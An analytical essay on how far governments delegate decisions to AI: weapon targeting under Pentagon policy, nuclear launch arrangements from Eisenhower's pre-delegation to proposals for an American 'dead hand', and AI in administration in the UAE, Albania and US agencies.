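The directive's main check is a review by senior officials, which certain autonomous weapons must pass before formal development and again before the armed forces receive them. At the time of the update, Michael Horowitz, then a Pentagon official, told Breaking Defense (2023) that these reviewers were "ultimately making the call". Defensive systems like Phalanx, which an operator supervises and can stop, may select and engage targets on their own when an attack leaves little time to respond. As with the ship's captain and his gun, senior people decide which machines may fire by themselves and under what conditions, and nobody needs to approve each shot.

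However, the review applies to weapons, and software that picks targets for a human pilot may not look like one. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the whole AI-enabled chain, from combining sensor data to deciding what to strike, should count as a weapon system in its own right. Otherwise, an army could hand most targeting work to software while every missile it fired remained officially under human control.

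In 2026 the Trump administration pushed for faster adoption on several fronts:

- In January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth introduced an AI strategy intended to speed up adoption across the Pentagon. Agreements with eight companies to put AI on classified networks followed in May, according to ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*.
- On 5 June Donald Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and a review every year after that. The deadline passed in early September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December.
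- On 28 September Hegseth signed a memo on counter-drone weapons telling commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using them. Anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation, as ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports. The memo did not change the rules for using such weapons in operations.
- On 30 September he announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer.

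The counter-drone memo shows that pressure can come from above as well as from the battlefield. Officials must sign their name to a reason for refusing a weapon but need no extra signature to approve one. Within weeks of Trump's order, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the Pentagon with a related concern about the haste over the directive. He asked how the new version would prevent autonomous weapons and targeting software from attacking American troops, and warned that an adversary might deliberately trigger accidents in "hastily fielded systems" (Gallego 2026).

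The new command is less radical than its name suggests. Its leaders say its mission is to build cheap unmanned systems quickly and in large numbers and to win "the cost exchange", according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, and many unmanned systems have human pilots. The Pentagon plans to name a commander by 7 January 2027 and to have the command working at a basic level by 1 October. Vincent reports that creating it requires legislation. However, National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* says that the president could establish it under existing law and tell Congress within 60 days, though the Senate would have to confirm its commander and its planned budget powers might need a new law. According to the memo Vincent obtained, Hegseth can delegate the powers he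 already has if Congress does not act.

Trump's memorandum combines this haste with rules meant to protect command. It defines the chain of command as a succession of individuals, holds commanders responsible for how their units use AI, and directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable or alter a system that American forces depend on. Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, note that accountability stays inside the military rather than passing to outside regulators. This suggests that a president can press his officers to delegate to machines while tightening his own control over both the officers and the suppliers.

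### One strike, step by step

"Targeting" covers many decisions, and AI has taken over some much more than others. The table follows an imaginary American strike on a mobile missile launcher in a war like the one with Iran. It assumes the Pentagon's account of its own practice is accurate.

| Step | In this strike | Who or what decides | What AI has changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| War aims | Destroy the enemy's missile force | The president | Nothing visible |
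| Target categories | Launchers, fuel depots and command posts | The regional commander, within the president's and defense secretary's orders | Little |
| Permitted civilian harm | How many expected deaths need a senior officer's approval | The president and defense secretary set the limits, and commanders apply them | Little, though people have changed the rules |
| Finding the target | A launcher under trees near a village | Software flags it and an analyst confirms it | A great deal |
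| Weapon and timing | A missile at night, when the road is empty | A planning officer, using software's estimates of damage | Some |
| Approval | Permission to fire | An officer | Nothing formally, though he relies on what the software has shown him |
| Final approach | The missile flies to the launcher | The weapon's guidance | Little here, but in some drones and interceptors software also picks the target |

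Leaders have sometimes chosen targets personally. During the bombing of North Vietnam, Lyndon Johnson and a few advisers approved targets over Tuesday lunches, partly because they feared that a badly chosen target would bring China into the war. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, commanders needed Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld's approval for any strike likely to kill more than 30 civilians. By the air commander's later account, they sent him more than 50 such proposals, and he approved them all. No president could review targets one by one at the pace claimed for Iran. Later presidents still approved some strikes, as Trump did with the 2020 strike that killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani, but they left most targets to their officers long before AI could find them. AI has therefore mostly taken over work from analysts and junior officers.

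Setting the rules has meanwhile become more important, because one decision about permitted civilian harm now governs a thousand strikes in a day. *As Hegseth Touts Autonomous Warfare Command, Human Rights Expert Pushes Civilian Protections*, from the progressive outlet Common Dreams, reports Hegseth's contempt for "stupid rules of engagement" and his dismantling of offices meant to reduce civilian deaths. Such choices by a political leader may affect more lives than the choice between a human analyst and a program.

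The leader who sets the rules depends on the software in turn. If it counts ten people in a house that holds thirty, his limit means little, and he will probably not find out. If it misidentifies 5% of targets, a day of 1,000 strikes will include 50 wrong ones that nobody in authority chose. The software also filters which targets officers consider at all, which is the power over the agenda that Bachrach and Baratz described. Some of the real authority over individual strikes has therefore moved to the software, or to the people who built it, even where an officer approves every strike.

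Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay explain why the steps have moved to AI so unevenly. In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), they treat AI as a way to make predictions easily, by using data to fill in missing information. An army can use AI to predict whether a shape under the trees is a launcher, but deciding how many villagers' lives the launcher is worth takes judgement, because the answer depends on what people value and data cannot settle it. When predictions become easier to make, armies use more of them and need more judgement to decide what to do with the results. Goldfarb and Lindsay conclude that AI will make people more important in war.

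This describes the table well, but it leaves out how easily a prediction can hide a judgement, since somebody had to decide which men count as fighters before the software could learn to recognise them. Goldfarb and Lindsay also wrote before language models could draft a plan and generate arguments for it. A commander who asks such a model which targets matter most is asking for something close to a judgement. The Pentagon says it is building a network of AI agents to give commanders faster information, with human judgement at the centre of each targeting decision, which fits the division Goldfarb and Lindsay describe. But the joint targeting doctrine revised in April also includes the prospect of AI starting actions that people only monitor.

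Lindsay's later article is more sceptical about the technology itself. He argues that AI succeeds in commerce because companies have plenty of data, repeated chances to learn and stable rules, whereas wars are rare, confusing and lawless. He joked that war "at machine speed" is always ten years away. The war in Ukraine has weakened his point about data, because years of drone footage from the same front have given both sides plenty to learn from. His broader scepticism has held up better, because the machines that act alone there mostly do narrow, repetitive jobs such as hitting a drone or finishing an attack that a pilot began.

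### Could an army go back?

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect the delegation to be permanent. Like Kulveit and his co-authors, they describe competition eroding human control through many small, sensible decisions. Once AI sets the pace, they argue, people need more AI to keep up, and they lose the skills to take over again. Removing AI from the armed forces would then endanger the country, because an army without it would lose to one that had kept it.

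Their argument is mostly about the economy, and they extend it to the military in one short paragraph without evidence from any war. Schmidt had founded a drone company and Wang's company sold AI to the Pentagon, so they knew the field but also had a stake in it. Still, the mechanism they describe also applies to the half-strength unit. If its commander switched off the autonomy, he would have a third as many drones in the air and would have to find operators after the army had stopped training them. US senators seem to take the loss of skills seriously. A section of the Senate's defence bill would require the Pentagon to study how AI affects "essential warfighter skills", according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, though the bill may not become law in that form.

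The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic was a small test of how quickly a government can stop using an AI supplier. On 27 February 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using Anthropic's technology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). The next day an American destroyer was firing Tomahawk missiles in the campaign against Iran. In June, Bloomberg's report still described Anthropic as supplying tools to the Pentagon's classified networks, including for operations in Iran, so the president's order evidently did not remove the company from those networks at once. The case shows dependence on one product more than dependence on AI, since the Pentagon had other suppliers it could turn to, and it doesn't show whether the tools chose targets.

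A ruler can depend on AI without losing command. No modern army could give up radio without losing a war, yet radio gave generals more control over their troops. AI that chooses targets is less like radio, because it affects what happens as well as carrying orders, but a president who depends on it can still end the war, forbid a category of target or lower the limit on civilian deaths. If Hendrycks and colleagues are right, he loses the option of fighting without it. That option matters most to a ruler who begins to suspect the system, because without it he might have to choose between using a weapon he doesn't trust and accepting likely defeat.

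The pressure to hand targeting to AI varies by mission. Ukraine's leaders could order a person to approve every interception by Octopus, and the order would probably work, but more Russian drones would reach the cities. They would lose very little by requiring the same approval for long-range strikes, which they plan days in advance.

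## Why has the decision to use nuclear weapons stayed with people?

An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and a missile from a submarine about 15. The president would have less than ten minutes to choose a response after officers had checked the warning and reached him. If he hesitated, he might lose his weapons, his means of giving orders and his life. A ruler has less time and more to fear in this decision than in any other. Yet no government is publicly known to have let a machine decide on its own to launch nuclear weapons, although the Soviet Union came close.

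### Always and never

A government wants its nuclear weapons always to work when a legitimate leader orders their use, and never to work without such an order. The political scientist Peter Feaver called this the always/never problem. Most measures that help with one goal hurt the other. If every weapon needs a code from the capital, a rogue colonel can't fire one, but an enemy can disarm the country by destroying the capital. If the colonels hold the codes, the country can still fire its weapons after losing the capital, but a colonel may fire one by mistake or on his own initiative.

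Under assertive command, the leadership keeps tight central control over the weapons, while under delegative command more people have the authority or physical means to use them.

China has long been an example of assertive command. For decades it stored most of its warheads away from its missiles, so the officers at a missile base could not have launched a nuclear attack. Only the top leadership can order one. China has since loaded missiles into new silos, and the Pentagon believes it is preparing to launch on warning, before enemy warheads land.

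Britain always has a nuclear-armed submarine at sea and trusts its officers with the ability to fire without a code from ashore. Each prime minister writes letters by hand telling the submarine commanders what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. A commander would open his letter only after concluding that this had happened.

Feaver expected governments to prefer assertive command when they distrust their officers, and to delegate more when they might have to fire quickly. France had reason to distrust its officers in April 1961, when rebel generals seized Algiers while a nuclear device was ready at a test site in the Sahara. Scientists exploded it a few days later, and historians still argue about whether the government hurried the test to keep the device from the rebels.

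A ruler who in peacetime closely guards the decision to use nuclear weapons may still delegate it in a crisis, when a mistake would be most dangerous. The Nautilus Institute's *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?* suggests that states that cannot risk their weapons failing may loosen control as a crisis develops. Giles David Arceneaux argues that delegating this authority early in a crisis makes nuclear war more likely.

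### American locks and the president's order

In 1960 members of Congress visiting NATO bases in Europe found allied aircraft loaded with American nuclear bombs, with a lone American sentry as the main safeguard. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks for the American weapons stationed there. These locks, called permissive action links, keep a weapon from exploding until someone enters a code. The United States later put coded locks on its bombers' weapons and its land-based missiles too, but its missile submarines had none until the 1990s.

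The president alone can authorise the use of American nuclear weapons, and neither Congress nor the military can overrule him. Below the president, at least two people normally have to act together. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2019), this two-person rule is common throughout the chain of command in nuclear states, but several of those states give one person the legal authority to order an attack.

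The locks give the president less control than many people assume. Bruce Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, wrote that the American and Russian armed forces held all the codes needed to order an all-out attack. The locks could stop a bomber crew or a lieutenant in a missile silo from acting alone, but the president, as rulers always have, depended on his top commanders to obey him.

A president's subordinates sometimes prepare to question an order before carrying it out. In August 1974, during Richard Nixon's last days in office, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger reportedly told commanders to check any unusual order from the White House with him, though he had no legal power to block one.

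### Eisenhower's secret instructions

Pre-delegation is permission that leaders give subordinates in advance to use weapons if the leaders can't be reached. President Dwight Eisenhower began it in the mid-1950s with air defence. The National Security Archive's *Deployments Had Dangerous Potential Because of Predelegation Arrangements* (2010) describes US plans to use thousands of nuclear weapons against Soviet bombers. Waiting for permission could have let the bombers through.

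In May 1957 Eisenhower gave a broader authorisation, and in late 1959 he approved instructions for his top commanders, which William Burr (2001) published. They let the commanders of the Strategic Air Command and of American forces in Europe and the Atlantic, among others, use nuclear weapons if the enemy attacked American territory or a major American force and there was no time or no way to reach the president. The permission lapsed as soon as they could reach him or his successor. The attack did not have to be nuclear, so if Soviet-bloc troops had overrun the Americans in West Germany with conventional weapons, the commander in Europe could have started a nuclear war himself.

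Eisenhower was careful about who received this power. At a meeting in June 1958 he objected that delegating to a "local commander would be getting pretty far out". He wanted only six or seven commanders to read the instructions, and he wanted them to certify that they had shown them to nobody else. In November 1959 he asked Thomas Gates, the deputy defense secretary, to meet the commanders and make sure they all understood the instructions the same way. Like Stalin in 1942, he gave real power to professional soldiers but kept control over which soldiers had it.

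Burr recalls that the political scientist Peter Roman asked why civilian leaders willingly gave up control over something so important and accepted the extra danger. Part of the answer is that Eisenhower gave up little control that he expected to be able to use. His instructions delegating approval for nuclear strikes applied mainly when he was dead, cut off or out of time, and so could not have given the order himself. The danger was that commanders might wrongly believe such a moment had arrived. Kennedy and Johnson seem to have continued the arrangement. In 1998 unnamed sources said parts of it still existed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show*.

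### The Soviet Dead Hand

Soviet leaders from Leonid Brezhnev onwards feared that American missiles could kill them within minutes, according to *Gorbachev and the End of the Arms Race*, a page about the journalist David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand*. Their answer was a system called Perimeter, or the Dead Hand, which could order retaliation after they were gone. Blair pieced together how it worked from interviews with its designers and operators, and from a test that American intelligence had tracked on 13 November 1984:

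1. In a crisis, the Soviet General Staff sends a message to a radio station in a bunker near Moscow. The message includes part of the unlock codes that the General Staff normally withholds from lower ranks.
2. Equipment at the station checks whether it has lost contact with the General Staff and whether nuclear weapons are exploding nearby.
3. If both are true, the system puts together a launch order, including the codes, and sends it by radio to sites up to 600 miles away.
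4. Rockets carrying transmitters take off from these sites by themselves. In a flight of about 30 minutes they broadcast the order to missiles across the country.
5. The missiles fire without any action by their own crews.

The only people left in the process were the General Staff, who had to switch the system on, and a few officers in the bunker. Accounts differ on how much those officers decided. Blair wrote that they only carried out certain mechanical procedures and that everything else was automatic. IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded* describes a system that passed launch authority to whoever was on duty, who might have been a minister or a 25-year-old junior officer. An account on the blog Daily Kos (2009) describes three or four officers with a checklist, and a planned version without them that the Soviets dropped as too risky. If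 the officers would have followed the checklist whatever they thought, the machine would have made the decision in practice.

Two of Perimeter's designers said it was meant to prevent a hasty launch, according to WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again*, which quotes a Wired article. A leader who was sure his country would retaliate even if he died could wait to see whether a warning of an attack was real. On that account, the Soviets automated the last step to give people more time for the earlier ones.

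The Soviets had reason to want the extra time. In September 1983 their new warning satellites indicated that five American missiles were on the way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, thought a real attack would involve many more, so he reported the warning as a false alarm. He had no authority to launch missiles, but his report determined what his superiors heard.

### A proposal for an American dead hand

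Lowther and McGiffin (2019), two specialists who had taught nuclear command to the US Air Force, made the best-known case for giving AI a part in the launch decision. *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* argued that new Russian and Chinese weapons were leaving the president less time to decide. A hypersonic cruise missile, for example, might arrive six minutes after launch. The paper listed three ways the United States could respond without automation: build forces that would survive a first strike, attack first when intelligence showed that an attack was coming, or put its own missiles close enough to frighten its enemies into negotiating.

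The last option was an AI system that would detect an attack, choose among responses the president had already approved, and direct the forces. They acknowledged that it would go further than Perimeter, because it would assess the attack and select the response itself. They wrote that AI was "no panacea" and that their main concern was the shrinking time to respond, whichever remedy the country chose.

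Luke O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, replied that the time to respond to an attack was not shrinking much. Over long distances, the new Russian gliding warheads are slower than ordinary ballistic missiles and so give more warning, and submarines had been able to fire cruise missiles at Washington for decades. He also doubted that an automated system would cope in a crisis, when the enemy would be feeding false information to American sensors and destroying some of them. Lowther and McGiffin had cited the program that mastered the board game Go, but a Go program always has the correct position of every piece.

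O'Brien preferred cheaper remedies, such as more mobile command posts, British-style letters for submarine commanders, and a presidential aircraft that could refuel in flight. James Winnefeld (2019), in *A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision*, proposed giving the president the option of a delayed response, so that he would not have to decide while the missiles were in the air.

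Lowther (2019), in *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, objected that critics expected AI to be perfect although people also make mistakes under stress. He argued that several layers of checks had kept human error from causing a nuclear disaster, and that AI would need the same. His point about error rates is fair, but a person who doubts a warning can look for a reason to wait, as Petrov did, while a program will do so only if its designers foresaw the need.

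In 2024 the two men restated the proposal in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, published in War on the Rocks. A new president would go through possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would remind the president of that choice during an attack. In automatic mode, which the president could switch on during a crisis, it would match the attack to the closest scenario and order the response chosen for it. Several differently designed algorithms would have to agree on each assessment, and people would step in if the algorithms disagreed.

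The last safeguard has the always/never problem again. As an invented example, suppose three programs check each warning. Each wrongly reports an attack in 1% of ambiguous events and misses 5% of real attacks, and their errors are independent. If any one program can trigger a response, the system responds wrongly to about 3% of ambiguous events but misses only one real attack in 8,000. If all three must agree, it responds wrongly to one ambiguous event in a million, but in about 14% of real attacks at least one program misses the attack. People would then have to decide in the few minutes that the system was meant to save. If the programs rely on the same damaged sensor, their errors are not independent and requiring agreement protects much less.

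The proposal leaves the president with formal authority, because he chooses every response and decides when to switch the system to automatic. But a real attack may match none of the scenarios he planned for. For example, he might plan one response to an attack on missile silos and another to an attack on cities. If a strike instead hit a naval base beside a city, software would have to determine which of the two attacks it more closely resembled.

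| Arrangement | What leaders settle beforehand | Who or what judges that an attack has happened | Who or what orders the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eisenhower's instructions | Which commanders may respond, and to what | A senior commander | The same commander |
| British letters | What a submarine commander should do if the government is gone | The commander | The commander |
| Perimeter | Whether to switch it on | Sensors | Officers in the bunker, or the system if they only follow a checklist |
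| Lowther and McGiffin's automatic mode | A response to each scenario, and when to switch it on | Software | Software |

### What governments have promised

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026, lists similar commitments by Britain, France, Russia, India and Pakistan. It lists none by North Korea or by Israel, which does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons. Russia told the 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that human judgement plays a decisive role in its nuclear forces, with strict oversight by its highest leaders.

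The commitments cover different things. In 2022 the Biden administration promised to keep a person in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions, which would include much of the work on warnings and options. Biden and Xi mentioned only the decision to use nuclear weapons. In section 1638 of the defence act for 2025, Congress made it American policy that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions" in executing the president's decisions. Lowther and McGiffin's automatic mode would seem to break that policy, since no person would act after the president switched it on. It might still satisfy the Biden-Xi wording, because a person would have chosen the response.

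In May 2026 the Trump administration promised to keep a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use. The Arms Control Association notes that the nuclear states have no agreed definitions or guidelines for AI in nuclear operations, and that the major nuclear powers are not discussing how to enforce the human-in-the-loop principle.

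### AI around the decision

Hardly anyone in the 2026 debate wants AI to order a nuclear launch. NTI's *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* calls automated retaliation highly risky and advises against it. In 2024 General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said that "we must never allow artificial intelligence to make those decisions for us", TechSpot reported. He did expect AI to improve the information that people use in those decisions.

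The debate is therefore about how much AI should do before the president decides. The Federation of American Scientists' *On the Precipice* (2026) argues that the United States should build AI into its nuclear command systems as it replaces their ageing equipment, while keeping meaningful human control. The federation's *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* suggests that AI could give leaders more time by sorting satellite and radar data faster. It also warns that AI could help one country track another's hidden forces, which might lead the second country to build more weapons.

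More time would help only if the warnings were right. On 3 June 1980 American screens showed hundreds and then thousands of Soviet missiles, and bomber crews started their engines. Officers checked the satellites and radars, which had detected nothing, and engineers traced the alarm to a faulty computer chip. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) points out that people don't normally know how an AI system reaches its conclusions. If such a system had merged the satellite and radar data into a single assessment, the officers would have found it harder to check.

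Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first ran the Pentagon's AI centre, fears that such merging could give leaders false confidence, according to the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*. Planning software could also determine which options reach the president, who would have very little time to ask for others.

The American armed forces do not seem to be hurrying to use AI in nuclear operations. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) judged in June that nuclear operations were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to the use of AI for intelligence, planning and office work. The Pentagon was, however, using AI to protect nuclear command systems from hackers. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* calls for military officials to report regularly on the AI tools they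 use in nuclear operations, and for independent audits.

### How much a rare decision can show

The nuclear record supports the claim that rulers would keep command, but less strongly than it first appears to. A Ukrainian commander who refuses to automate his drones may lose ground that week, but a president loses nothing on an ordinary day by refusing to automate launch. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so no government has lost a nuclear war because its leader decided too slowly, or seen a rival win one by automating.

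Governments also found other ways to relieve time pressure, such as submarines that the enemy can't find. These can retaliate days after an attack, so leaders have less need to decide within ten minutes. Front-line brigades and tax offices have no equivalent, because their work cannot wait.

Leaders' horror of nuclear war is another reason not to generalise from nuclear weapons to tasks such as welfare payments or police patrols, which few rulers dread in the same way. A report on American presidents' experience of nuclear decisions, reposted by The Republic of Agora (2025), found that plans for total nuclear war horrified them, and that they made threats but tried to avoid using the weapons. A leader who dreads a decision that much has good reason not to hand it to anyone who might dread it less, whether a general or a machine.

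The record is also stronger evidence that people kept the decision than that rulers kept it themselves. Eisenhower shared it with generals, British prime ministers leave it to submarine commanders if the government is gone, and the Soviet Perimeter system may have left it to junior officers. Fear of being killed before they could give the order was enough to make leaders delegate. They delegated to people rather than machines partly because the machines of the time could not reliably tell an attack from a false alarm, and better machines would weaken that reason.

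AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* predicts that no government will let machines launch nuclear weapons. A law North Korea adopted in 2022 complicates this prediction because it provides for an "automatic" nuclear strike if an attack endangers the country's command system. Officers, not machines, might carry out the strike, and the law may be partly a bluff, but Kim Jong Un wants his enemies to believe that killing him would not prevent it.

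The Federation of American Scientists notes that countries may have no way to verify whether humans control another country's nuclear weapons. Eisenhower's instructions on using nuclear weapons stayed secret for more than 20 years, so if a government automated part of its launch system today, the public might not learn of it until the 2040s.

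## Would rulers let AI run administration or set strategy?

Leaders keep close control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but they let thousands of officials they have never met assess taxes, issue passports and inspect kitchens, and a mistake by one of these officials rarely endangers the leaders. If an AI system wrongly refuses a building permit, the applicant can complain and an official can reverse the decision. Administration also consists of many similar decisions, so a government can test a system on last year's applications and count its errors before relying on it, which it can't do with a palace guard.

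Rulers also have selfish reasons to want fewer officials. Some officials take bribes, some leak documents, and a few use their posts to build a following. When Stalin became general secretary of the Communist Party in 1922, the post seemed mostly administrative, but it let him fill jobs across the country with people who owed him their careers. By the end of the decade he had defeated rivals who had once been better known. If software had filled those jobs under rules set by the whole leadership, Stalin would have had much less to offer potential supporters.

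### What a ruler loses with his clerks

Rulers also use jobs and favours to secure loyalty. A government job gives a household an income that may end if the ruler falls. A minister who is free to bend the rules can win support by speeding up someone's licence or sending a road contract to an ally's company. If software decided these cases and treated all applicants alike, the minister could not offer such favours.

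Suppose a ministry pays 10,000 clerks $20,000 a year each, and software could do their work for $20 million a year. If the ruler dismisses the clerks, he saves $180 million a year, but 10,000 households lose a reason to prefer him to a rival. If he keeps paying them while the software makes the decisions, he spends an extra $20 million a year, but the clerks still depend on him and can no longer sell decisions. A ruler who worries about his officials might prefer the second option despite the waste.

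Favours are worth most where large sums are at stake, as with land, mining rights and public contracts. We should expect a self-interested ruler to automate passport applications early and leave contracts to people he has chosen. Leaders of established democracies have less to lose from automation, because many of these countries gave up this kind of patronage long ago. American presidents used to give federal jobs to their party's supporters. In 1881 a man who had failed to get such a job shot President James Garfield, and two years later Congress passed the Pendleton Act, which began to fill these jobs by examination instead.

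### The Emirates' cabinet adviser

The United Arab Emirates, a federation of seven monarchies, has some of the most ambitious plans for using AI in government. Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, the ruler of Dubai, chairs its cabinet as prime minister. In April 2025 the cabinet approved an office that would use AI to help draft and revise laws, and officials expected this to cut the time needed by up to 70%.

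On 2 September 2026 the UAE cabinet launched the Cabinet AI Advisor. It consists of 32 AI advisers, according to the state news agency WAM's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, sets out three messages* (2026). They assess each proposal's financial, economic, social and environmental effects, compare it with practice abroad and recommend what to do, using "an approved set of inputs and sources". They will also follow up on how ministries carry out decisions. The system will connect each new topic to past cabinet decisions, according to The National's *Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid announces AI curriculum for all schools in UAE* (2026).

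The Advisor's official power is to recommend. At the same meeting, however, the cabinet approved a system that uses AI to help issue its decisions, to keep work going and decide quickly. The system might only draft the text of decisions that ministers have already made, or it might issue routine decisions that no minister has discussed, which would delegate much more to AI.

Several of the people around the Advisor are relatives of the two most powerful rulers. Two of the prime minister's sons, one of them the defence minister, attended the September meeting, as did two of the president's brothers. One brother runs the interior ministry and therefore the police. The other, Sheikh Mansour, chairs a ministerial council that reviews policies and legislation and then advises the cabinet, according to WAM's *Mohammed bin Rashid renames Ministerial Development Council as Ministerial Council* (2026).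 The Emirati rulers still guard against coups by putting trusted people in key posts, while using AI for paperwork.

They have bigger plans for services. In April 2026 the UAE government set a target of moving half of its sectors, services and operations within two years to "agentic" AI, which carries out tasks by itself. In November the cabinet approved a strategy for doing so. WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026) reports that the strategy also aims to halve the time needed to carry out government operations and develop strategies. An assistant called Mira will open to the public in March 2027. The National's *UAE unveils FedAI platform to build 'fastest, most efficient government'* (2026) reports that Mira will first handle work permits, passports, health care and education.

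Two details of the plan fit a ruler's interests especially well. The government intends to run at least 90% of its AI systems on its own secure infrastructure and to give ministries one shared point of access. Using its own infrastructure would make it harder for a supplier to cut the government off, and whoever controls the access point could see which systems each ministry uses. The government also plans to train 80,000 federal employees, "from ministers and senior executives to new joiners", according to Zawya's *UAE to use Agentic AI in 50% of government operations*. Emirati citizens have long relied on government jobs, so we would expect rulers who want to keep citizens' loyalty to retrain staff. But a government that cared only about efficiency would also have to train its staff.

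Most of this is still a plan. According to Gulf News' *UAE's next AI leap*, the government has also set a target of improving the quality and accuracy of its work by 90%, but progress would be hard to check without an agreed starting point. There is no publicly known case of ministers changing a decision or a law because of the Advisor.

### Albania's AI "minister"

Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced a plan to automate decisions that a self-interested ruler should want to keep. In September 2025 he presented Diella, a chatbot, as the minister for public procurement. The Hungarian report *Mesterséges intelligenciával generált miniszter került az albán kormányba* (444, 2025) quotes him as promising that decisions on tenders would move from the ministries to Diella step by step and that procurement would become 100% free of corruption.

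Albania's prime minister, Rama, argued for Diella, the country's AI minister, on the grounds that it had no relatives. He calls Albania a country of cousins, where everyone knows someone. Tirana Times' *Albania's AI Minister Diella Sued by Actor Over Image Use* (2026) reports that he also joked that Diella was his daughter and "very loyal to her father". The joke had some truth in it, because the state agency that runs Diella answers directly to the prime minister, according to Kosmo's *Albaniens KI-Ministerin vor Gericht*. If tender decisions really moved from the ministries to that agency, ministers would lose favours to hand out and the prime minister could gain them. Jorida Tabaku, an opposition member of parliament, warned that the AI might become a black box that centralises power.

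In December 2025 anti-corruption prosecutors put the agency's director and her deputy under house arrest. The case includes allegations of rigged tenders and of kidnapping a businessman to make him withdraw from a bid, according to El País' *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa en el que la IA combate* (2026). The people who build a chatbot and supply its data can still favor their relatives.

Diella's actual powers turned out to be small. Rama said he was delegating only the fast processing of data, not final decisions. Opposition members of parliament challenged the decrees behind the appointment, and the Constitutional Court rejected their request on 8 October 2026. Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) summarises the reasoning, which the court published in November. The judges described Diella as a tool for processing procurement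 data, with no legal personality and no capacity to act independently. They said that technology cannot create, extend or transfer the powers that the law gives to officials, and that the responsible official is always answerable.

The opposition lost the case because the court found that it lacked jurisdiction, and the court never confirmed that the appointment was constitutional, according to ATV's *Пропао покушај разрјешења албанске АИ министарке*. Two judges dissented and would have struck the provisions down, according to *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026). Diella remains in place but has no power to award contracts, and nobody appears to have documented a tender that it decided.

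### AI in American agencies

In the United States, officials used AI with less ceremony and probably more effect. In early 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting office that Elon Musk led in practice, looked for contracts to cancel at the Department of Veterans Affairs. ProPublica found that a DOGE engineer had written a program that gave a language model the first few pages of each contract and asked whether the department could do without it. The program flagged more than 2,000 contracts. It valued more than a thousand at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000.

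The department said its staff reviewed contracts before cancelling any. The reporters found at least two dozen cancelled contracts that had been on the program's list. Officials might have cancelled some of them anyway, but the list still determined which contracts they looked at first. DOGE also planned to use AI to find tens of thousands of federal regulations to abolish. Abolishing a regulation is harder than cancelling a contract, because agencies usually have to publish a proposed repeal, answer public comments and defend the result in court.

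US federal rules formally leave the decision with people. In April 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to provide human oversight and a way to appeal when AI is the main basis for a decision with legal or similarly serious effects on someone, though agencies can grant waivers. By November 2025 the head of the government's personnel office had said that the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) no longer existed as a central body.

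| | What leaders announced | What the AI may officially do | Status in late 2026 | Publicly known effect on decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emirati cabinet adviser | Faster and more accurate cabinet decisions | Recommend, and help to issue decisions | Running since September 2026 | None |
| Emirati services | AI in half of government operations within two years | Depends on the service | Mira opens in March 2027 | Too early to tell |
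| Albania's Diella | Tenders free of corruption | Process data for officials | In place, after a failed court challenge | None |
| American contract review | Lower spending | Flag contracts for staff to review | DOGE gone as a central body | Possibly two dozen or more cancelled contracts |

The program with the least impressive title seems to have changed the most decisions. It also served the leaders, who wanted to cut spending faster than the department's staff would have. Like Forethought, Lazar and Cuéllar (2025), in *AI Agents and Democratic Resilience*, fear a much stronger version of this, in which a perfectly obedient AI bureaucracy would let leaders "wear the state like an exoskeleton".

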